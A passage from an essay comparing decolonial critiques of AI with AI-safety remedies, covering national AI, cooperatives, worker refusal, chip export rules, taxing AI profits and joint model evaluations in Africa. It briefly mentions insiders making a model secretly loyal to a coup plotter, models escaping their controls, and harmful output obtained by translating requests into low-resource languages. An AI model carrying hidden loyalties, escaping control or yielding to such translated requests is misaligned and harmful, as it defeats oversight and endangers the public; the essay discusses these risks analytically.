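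Sovereign AI does least to address the risk that institutions will stop needing people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials, if a government can control them, would not build up power of their own, take bribes or refuse orders on principle. A government would gain these advantages whether the model came from California or a national laboratory. A minister in Nairobi who replaced tax inspectors with Kenyan software would lose the same human check as one who bought the software from OpenAI.

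National ownership could even make matters worse, as it may have done in Andersen and Ross's oil states. A government that rents foreign AI would still need its citizens' taxes, but one that owned a very profitable AI industry could do without them, so ending a country's dependence on foreigners could also make its government less dependent on its own people. The comparison with oil is speculative, and few poorer countries are likely to earn that much from AI.

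### Ownership, organising and refusal

Other remedies give power to people instead of governments. In a data trust, trustees manage people's data on their behalf and decide who may use it. In a platform cooperative, the workers or users own the app. Acevedo, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Resisting Data Colonialism*, recommend community control of data and tell the story of Roxy, a migrant who cleans homes and offices in the United States. She paid a nonrefundable $900 deposit to join a platform where cleaners bid against each other for contracts. She would like her own app, with fair pay and accident insurance.

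If Roxy and 50 colleagues owned such an app, they could keep some of their income even after robots took over the cleaning, because they would own the business that used the robots. Few other decolonial remedies give people anything once nobody needs their work. But the cooperative would have to compete with companies that could afford many more robots, and its members would rely on the state to protect their property. A data trust has a further problem because it can bargain only while developers want its data.

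Data workers' unions bargain over pay, but engineers can sometimes refuse a whole project. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract lapse, and other companies took over the work. In 2024, Google dismissed about 50 people after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. Slobodian writes that such opposition "panicked the bosses" and pushed many of them to the right. Refusal could help prevent the coups that safety writers fear, because someone plotting a coup from inside an AI company would need engineers to make a model secretly loyal to them. This protection will last only as long as that work is done by engineers rather than AI.

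Acevedo and colleagues also want people to disengage from harmful data systems. Refusal works when a company wants something from the people who refuse, as Google did in Santiago. But a job applicant who won't let software assess her doesn't get the job. Kulveit and colleagues expect opting out to become harder as more of social and cultural life passes through AI, until some activities require AI the way a court case requires a lawyer.

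| Remedy | Institutions that no longer need people | Seizure of power by a few | Racing and misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinking | Could help, because planners may count jobs as a benefit | Could make it worse, because the state controls the surplus | Little effect, because the United States and China would carry on |
| Data sovereignty and localisation | Little effect, because local data can train AI that replaces local workers | Mixed: weakens foreign companies but helps a government spy on its people | Little effect, because developers can usually find other data |
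| National or regional AI | Little effect, or worse if the state can live on AI revenue | Mixed: harder to dominate the world, easier to take over one country | Mixed: small models hardly affect the race, but a very strong one adds a competitor |
| Digital non-alignment | Could help if members agreed to keep people in key jobs | Helps against foreign domination but not against a member's own ruler | Could help if the bloc made safety tests a condition of entry |
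| Open-weight models | Worse, because replacing people becomes cheaper | Mixed: ends exclusive access but also the developer's supervision | Worse for misuse, because nobody can recall a released model |
| Data trusts and cooperatives | Helps, because members can earn as owners | Helps a little by spreading wealth | Little effect |
| Worker organising | Helps while employers need the workers | Helps while plotters need staff | Helps a little, though other companies may take the work |
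| Refusal | Helps where a company needs the person or place | Little effect | Little effect, because others carry on |

The results for seizure of power are mixed mostly because some remedies move power from foreign companies to a government. Whether people gain then depends on how well they can control that government. Cardoso and Faletto's work on local elites would raise this question even without the safety arguments.

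### The cost of holding back

A country that kept people in jobs AI could do would also give up some of AI's economic benefits. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries do this to protect their people, the most powerful economies may end up being the ones whose people have the least power. They also expect companies to evade costly rules. They therefore think limits on AI's influence will mostly serve as "stopgaps" unless countries coordinate.

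Suppose two countries start with equally large economies. One restricts AI and grows by 2% a year, while the other does not and grows by 5%. After 50 years, the first economy is 2.7 times its original size and the second is 11.5 times. The cautious country is richer, but its share of their combined economy has fallen from half to 19%. The cautious country will then struggle to refuse if the other wants its land, energy or obedience.

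No decolonial critic seems to have answered this argument directly, but Amin's work suggests a good reply. A poor country has no lead to lose, because it already has very little influence over the world economy. It got into that position while competing on terms set by others. Delinking also doesn't require the country to give up AI, since Amin rejected any blanket refusal of foreign technology. He wanted each country to choose its own mixture of imported and traditional methods.

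A government could therefore welcome AI that diagnoses disease or advises farmers, and still insist on human judges, police officers and tax inspectors. They are a small part of any workforce, so keeping them would cost far less than keeping AI out of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues' own reasoning supports this approach, because people have less reason to evade a rule that costs them little. Ordinary workers would still lose the bargaining power their jobs once gave them, but cooperatives or public ownership could provide some of their income, and human officials would make it harder for a government to take that income away.

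The reply is weakest on defence. A country can keep human judges even if its neighbours don't, but it can't safely rely on human soldiers if its neighbours have better automated ones. Japan largely closed itself to Western trade for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and forced it to open its ports. Hickel's alliances might deter an attack for a time, but they would also push their members to buy or build military AI, which a ruler could turn on the population. Poorer countries could avoid choosing between that danger and weak defences only if the strongest military powers limited their own automated forces, and neither delinking nor open models would make them do that.

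## Would safety remedies reduce the dependency decolonial critics fear?

Safety writers want to limit what the strongest companies and states can do with AI, which neither delinking nor open models would achieve. But the safety remedies mostly protect people in general, so humans could keep control of AI while a data labeller in Nairobi remained as dependent on California as she is now. Safety writers rarely discuss dependency, so any conclusion about how their remedies would affect it is largely an inference.

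### Which humans stay in charge?

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people still have. The proposed measures include AI's share of GDP, counted separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, how much popular content people still create, and how complicated laws have become. Most of these measures don't distinguish between groups of people, so colonial Kenya would have scored very well on them because all the officials who ruled it were human.

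To detect dependency as well, researchers would have to record which humans make the decisions. Suppose a platform makes 100 important decisions a year about its Kenyan users. AI makes 5 of them, staff in California make 85 and staff in Nairobi make 10. Human influence is 95%, but Kenyan influence is only 10%. Anyone who collects the first figure could collect the second with little extra work.

Limits on AI's legal powers also leave foreign ownership untouched. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine want governments to ban AI systems from owning assets or shares, working as senior executives or sitting on company boards. A company owned entirely by Californians could comply with that ban. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, which could do more for poorer countries if their laws required the overseer to work locally. A Kenyan denied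 a loan by an AI system could then appeal to someone a Kenyan court can question.

Both groups also propose AI delegates, which would learn what a person wants and argue for it on her behalf. A Kenyan farmer could be represented in debates she has no time to follow. But the delegate would need to know a lot about her, and if an American company ran it, she would depend on that company for political representation as well as software. The delegate would help her only if she could switch suppliers and someone had tested it in her language.

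Drago and Laine's wider programme comes closer to decolonial ideas. They want cheap AI that small businesses can adapt to local knowledge, and tools that let people keep their data away from the large developers. They hope each person will eventually have AI that earns them money, which the state would tax as personal income. If this worked for a bookkeeper in Nairobi, Kenya would collect the tax.

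They also see that price could undermine this. An AI system that costs $20,000 a year may be cheap for a company replacing an employee but too expensive for the employee. In Kenya, where average earnings are $590 a month, a year's use would cost almost three years' pay. AI prices have fallen quickly since they wrote, but the bookkeeper's livelihood would still depend on a system rented from abroad unless she could run the model herself.

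### Who collects a tax on AI profits?

Kulveit and colleagues propose a progressive tax on revenue from AI, partly to redistribute money to people. Drago and Laine suggest a sovereign wealth fund that owns part of highly automated companies and pays a set share of the income directly to citizens. Neither proposal covers what would happen to people who lose their jobs in one country to a company that pays taxes in another.

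Suppose an American platform pays a Nairobi firm $5 million a year to moderate posts. The firm pays 1,000 workers $3,000 each, and Kenya collects $600,000 in taxes on their wages, their spending and the firm's profit. The platform then replaces the firm with an AI service that costs $2 million, so the platform's profit rises by $3 million. The AI developer, also American, earns $1 million in profit on the service. If the United States taxes this extra $4 million in profit at 30%, it raises $1.2 million.

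| | Before AI | AI, with an American tax | AI, with half the tax sent to Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of the Nairobi workers | $3 million | $0 | $0 |
| Kenya's tax revenue | $600,000 | $0 | $600,000 |
| American revenue from the extra profit | $0 | $1.2 million | $600,000 |

The American tax alone works as its supporters intend inside the United States, but Kenya loses the jobs and the revenue. Giving Kenya half of the tax revenue would fill the gap in its budget. But if Kenya gave all of that money to the former workers, each would get $600 a year instead of $3,000.

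Governments have already tried to share taxing rights more widely. In 2021, more than 130 of them backed a plan to let countries tax part of the profits that the largest multinationals earn from local customers. The treaty to carry this out never took effect, and the United States disowned the deal in January 2025. Even that plan assigned taxing rights by where a company's customers are, regardless of where its workers are, so Kenya would have gained some revenue for its Facebook users but no extra revenue for the content moderators who work there.

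Kenya stayed out of the 2021 deal and now taxes foreign digital companies at about 3% of their revenue from Kenyan users. If the platform in the example earned $20 million from those users, the tax would make up the lost $600,000. This works only for countries with enough paying customers, and the United States has threatened tariffs against governments that tax its technology companies. UN negotiators hope to finish a new tax convention in 2027, but the United States withdrew from the talks in February 2025. An AI tax would therefore do little for Kenya if the United States won't share the revenue.

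### Chips and "democratic countries"

Safety writers who fear a seizure of power don't want one country to hold all the compute. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) proposes that data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain be "distributed across democratic countries". Forethought's more tentative note *AGI and World Government* considers what should happen if the first project to build human-level AI grew into a world government, and favours a project that several democratic governments run together. The case for this is strong, since a president who wanted to misuse the project would need other governments' consent.

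The proposal's requirement that members be democracies doesn't exclude poorer countries such as India, Brazil and Ghana, which all elect their governments. But someone has to decide which countries count as democratic, and a country that hosts a data centre may not control it. Suppose ten countries run a project together and vote in proportion to the compute they supply. If the United States supplies 70%, the other nine can never outvote it. If each decision also needs the support of six member countries, the United States can still block proposals but can't decide alone.

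In practice, American policy doesn't follow the line between democracies and dictatorships. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, as well as to countries in several groups that already faced restrictions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They also need one for chips in any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries have for years included the Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt.

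The rule has an exception for buyers with American headquarters or an American parent company. If an American cloud company and a Brazilian one each want chips for a data centre in São Paulo, the American company can get them without a licence, as long as the exporter reports the sale. The Brazilian company has to wait for a licence that the US government may refuse. The rule favours foreign-owned data centres over locally owned ones, much as dos Santos saw with factory machinery.

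Malaysia was on the list even though it had accepted American terms in a trade agreement signed with the United States only thirteen months earlier. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Brazil and Malaysia had no say in that American affair.

There is still a serious security case for the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that issued it, says in its announcement that it wants to stop companies from getting around export limits by renting chips in third countries (BIS 2026). If a Chinese company could rent in Malaysia what it can't buy at home, a ban on shipments to China would achieve little. More generally, Sastry, Heim, Belfield et al. (2024) argue that chips are a good place to regulate AI because officials can detect large clusters,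 count chips and deny them to particular buyers, and because very few companies can make the best ones. Brazilians would also benefit if the controls prevented a war or an engineered pandemic.

That case supports checks on who uses the chips much better than it supports the exception. American courts can reach an American parent company more easily than a foreign one, which is a real advantage. But a Brazilian buyer could accept inspections and report its customers, which would address most of the risk of diversion without steering ownership towards American firms. Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed controls on compute can themselves concentrate power.

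### The nuclear bargain

Supporters of chip controls often compare them with controls on nuclear material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, five states kept their nuclear weapons and the other members gave up the right to build any. In return, the others were to get help with civilian nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The others also accepted international inspections, which gave each of them some assurance that its neighbours were not building nuclear weapons.

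The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a fairly good security record. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so, and nine have them today. But the five countries the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states never disarmed, and many governments resented the division between those five and everyone else. Indian politicians called it "nuclear apartheid", and Brazil refused to join until 1998.

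The chip rule restricts countries without offering them a bargain. Brazil never agreed to it and gets neither guaranteed access to compute nor a promise from the United States to limit its own most dangerous systems. A fairer version would require countries' consent, provide both of these, and use inspectors whom both sides trusted. It would also be harder to police than the nuclear bargain. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to no more than 5%, while bombs usually need about 90%, so inspectors can tell the difference. But the same chips can train both a model that reads X-rays and one that finds weaknesses in a hospital's computers.

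### Who takes part in AI governance?

The most concrete commitments are American. In 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House to test new models internally and with outside experts before release. The White House and American AI companies reached another voluntary accord in 2026.

Members of Congress have proposed stricter rules, including liability for developers whose models cause harm. A Nairobi hospital that uses American models might benefit if such a law made them safer, and it might win damages if American courts let foreigners sue. But the hospital would have no say in who writes the law or who tests the models.

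Other participants might add risks that an auditor has no reason to examine when checking whether a company's model could escape its controls. For example, Okolo and Raji report that the African Union's 2024 AI strategy lists environmental damage, unemployment, unequal access to AI and the erosion of indigenous knowledge among its risks.

International meetings are more inclusive but much weaker. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the 28 countries that signed the declaration at the first AI safety summit in 2023, and India hosted the 2026 summit. In 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue in which every member state can speak, but neither can impose binding rules on companies.

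In 2022, Marie-Therese Png, a co-author of *Decolonial AI*, described a "paradox of participation". *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the paradox this way: governance initiatives formally include people from the Global South but exclude them from decisions about priorities and resources. The paper tests whether this also happens when governments evaluate AI models together.

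Their main example is a joint test of AI agents that the international network of AI safety institutes ran in July 2025. Kenya is the network's only African member. Kenyan researchers designed new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili and checked the results. Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and the published records do not show Kenya running any model. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice its mistakes had little control over it.

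Poverty doesn't fully explain this division of work. Canada is a rich country, and the records of the network's three published exercises don't show it running a model either. The records can't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a different role.

The joint tests fit a pattern that Adan and colleagues found in twelve African evaluation projects, two of which were Kenya's contributions to such tests. Only two of the twelve were highly independent, and in both the African team controlled the test design, computing and funding. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on outside computing were at most partly independent. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers count being able to run and repeat a test as part of independence. But the computing need not be expensive. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 grant-funded hours on advanced chips to study how much data speech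 recognition needs in African languages.

The gap is wider for systems that governments already use. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than twenty published independent audits across the Global South in ten years, although researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. One audit, delivered in March 2020 and still unpublished, examined a system that scored 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for risks to their welfare. The auditors concluded that the system in practice detected poverty.

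Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame a lack of funding and legal duties more than a lack of skill, and want development banks and donors to require audits of the AI they pay for. They have an interest in this conclusion because their employer, Eticas, carries out such audits. Their evidence still supports it, since skilled auditors finished the child-welfare report but no one had to publish it. Adan and colleagues focus on control instead, and doubt that more resources on the same terms would help. The two positions are compatible if donors fund evaluators for several years and give up any say over what they test and publish.

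### When the response does the harm

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2024) worry about "response risk", the danger that an attempt to prevent a catastrophe itself causes serious harm. Their main example is nuclear weapons. The threat of sudden war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack, and to build a vast system of official secrecy. They call governments' tendency to reach for emergency powers in a crisis the "Stomp Reflex". They argue that a government could use the threat of human extinction to justify almost anything.

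Cremer and Kemp quote Bostrom's suggestion that a country's decision to develop a technology that threatens extinction could count as aggression and justify a pre-emptive violation of its sovereignty. Formerly colonised countries have particular reason to fear this idea. In 2003, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that did not exist, and the war and its aftermath killed hundreds of thousands of people. Cremer and Kemp's argument doesn't depend on Iraq, but the invasion shows who might be harmed by a mistaken response.

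Many safety writers could accept most of this. Drago and Laine oppose Bostrom's idea of fitting everyone with a surveillance device, as well as proposals to put all advanced AI under one national project or one global authority. They would rather strengthen defences against attacks, for example by monitoring wastewater for new diseases and checking who orders synthetic DNA. They also expect that governments would centralise control in a hurry after a disaster, so they think people who value liberty should work hardest to prevent one.

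Another reply is that doing nothing carries risks too, but Cremer and Kemp don't advise doing nothing. They favour banning dangerous technologies, which also requires enforcement. A worldwide ban on certain AI models would require someone to inspect data centres and punish countries that refused. Drago and Laine say one campaign group's plan would let a global body decide when anyone could train a model with more than a billion parameters, even if individual countries objected. That limit is far below the size of the best models, so the body could block modest projects in Lagos as well as giant ones in California.

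Slowing only the most capable models would be much better for poorer countries. Developers elsewhere could catch up, labellers and call-centre workers would keep their bargaining power for longer, and governments would have time to negotiate over taxes. But the delay would also postpone medical advances that poor countries badly need.

As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp propose that ordinary citizens debate and approve policies on extreme risks. They cite evidence that democracies avoid famines and some wars. But an elected Congress passed the Patriot Act, one of their examples of the Stomp Reflex, 45 days after the September 2001 attacks. Majority rule also does little to protect people who can't vote. American voters lose little when Brazil has trouble buying chips. Citizens' assemblies on AI would need members from the countries that the policies would harm, and a way to delay policies they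 reject.

### Remedies that could serve both sides

Independent evaluation is the most practical remedy that both sides could support. Models tend to produce more harmful content in languages with little training data, according to research that Adan and colleagues cite. A criminal anywhere could exploit that weakness by translating a request, so good testing in Kiswahili protects people in Toronto as well as in Nairobi. For evaluation to reduce dependency, Kenya's institute would need to run models on computers it controls, lead the work on at least one kind of harm, publish without permission and have funding that outlasts a single project. It would also need access to models before release, which none of the twelve African projects recorded having.

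Evaluators also need somebody who can act on their findings. Court-ordered examinations in Buenos Aires showed that the city had used a facial recognition system to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on its list of fugitives, and the court declared the system unconstitutional. A precedent for overseeing models that cross borders is the joint agency that Brazil and Argentina, former nuclear rivals, created in 1991, through which inspectors from each country check the other's nuclear facilities. Neighbouring countries could share AI evaluators in the same way and refuse to admit a model that failed their tests.

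Shared ownership of the AI industry would give people an income even if nobody needed their work. Suppose a global fund owned a tenth of the industry, and the industry made $500 billion a year in profit. The fund's share would be $50 billion, or about $6 a year for each of the world's 8.3 billion people. If annual profits reached $10 trillion, each person would get about $120 a year. So the fund would matter only if AI became enormously profitable. But governments would have to agree to it before then, while AI's future owners still had something to gain from the agreement.

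The payments should go directly to people, for example through mobile money accounts, because a ruler who received them could neglect citizens, as some rulers of oil states have. The fund's members would also need to hold its assets in several countries, because a government that hosts foreign assets can block them, as Western governments did in 2022 when they froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves. If all the fund's shares were held in New York, Kenyans would depend on American goodwill. Members would also need to agree in advance on who could suspend payments.

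Wider access to frontier models also appeals to both sides. Researchers who fear AI-enabled coups want opposition parties, auditors and foreign governments to have strong AI, so that no small group is far ahead of everyone else. Critics of dependency have their own reasons for wanting poorer countries to have it. Access on a supplier's terms would satisfy neither side for long. IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages, depended on a combination of five short-term sources of computing, any of which could have run out. Countries would need multi-year contracts, more than one supplier, and a model of their own to fall back on.

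Some AI abilities are too dangerous to share with everyone. A model that can find serious software flaws should go first to the people who fix them, and a model that could help design a pandemic pathogen may have to stay under close supervision. Safety writers and decolonial critics could still agree on who should get early access to the first kind of model. If that group includes the engineers who protect hospitals and banks in Nairobi as well as those in New York, the same release plan reduces both the risk of an attack and Kenya's dependence on foreigners to stop one.
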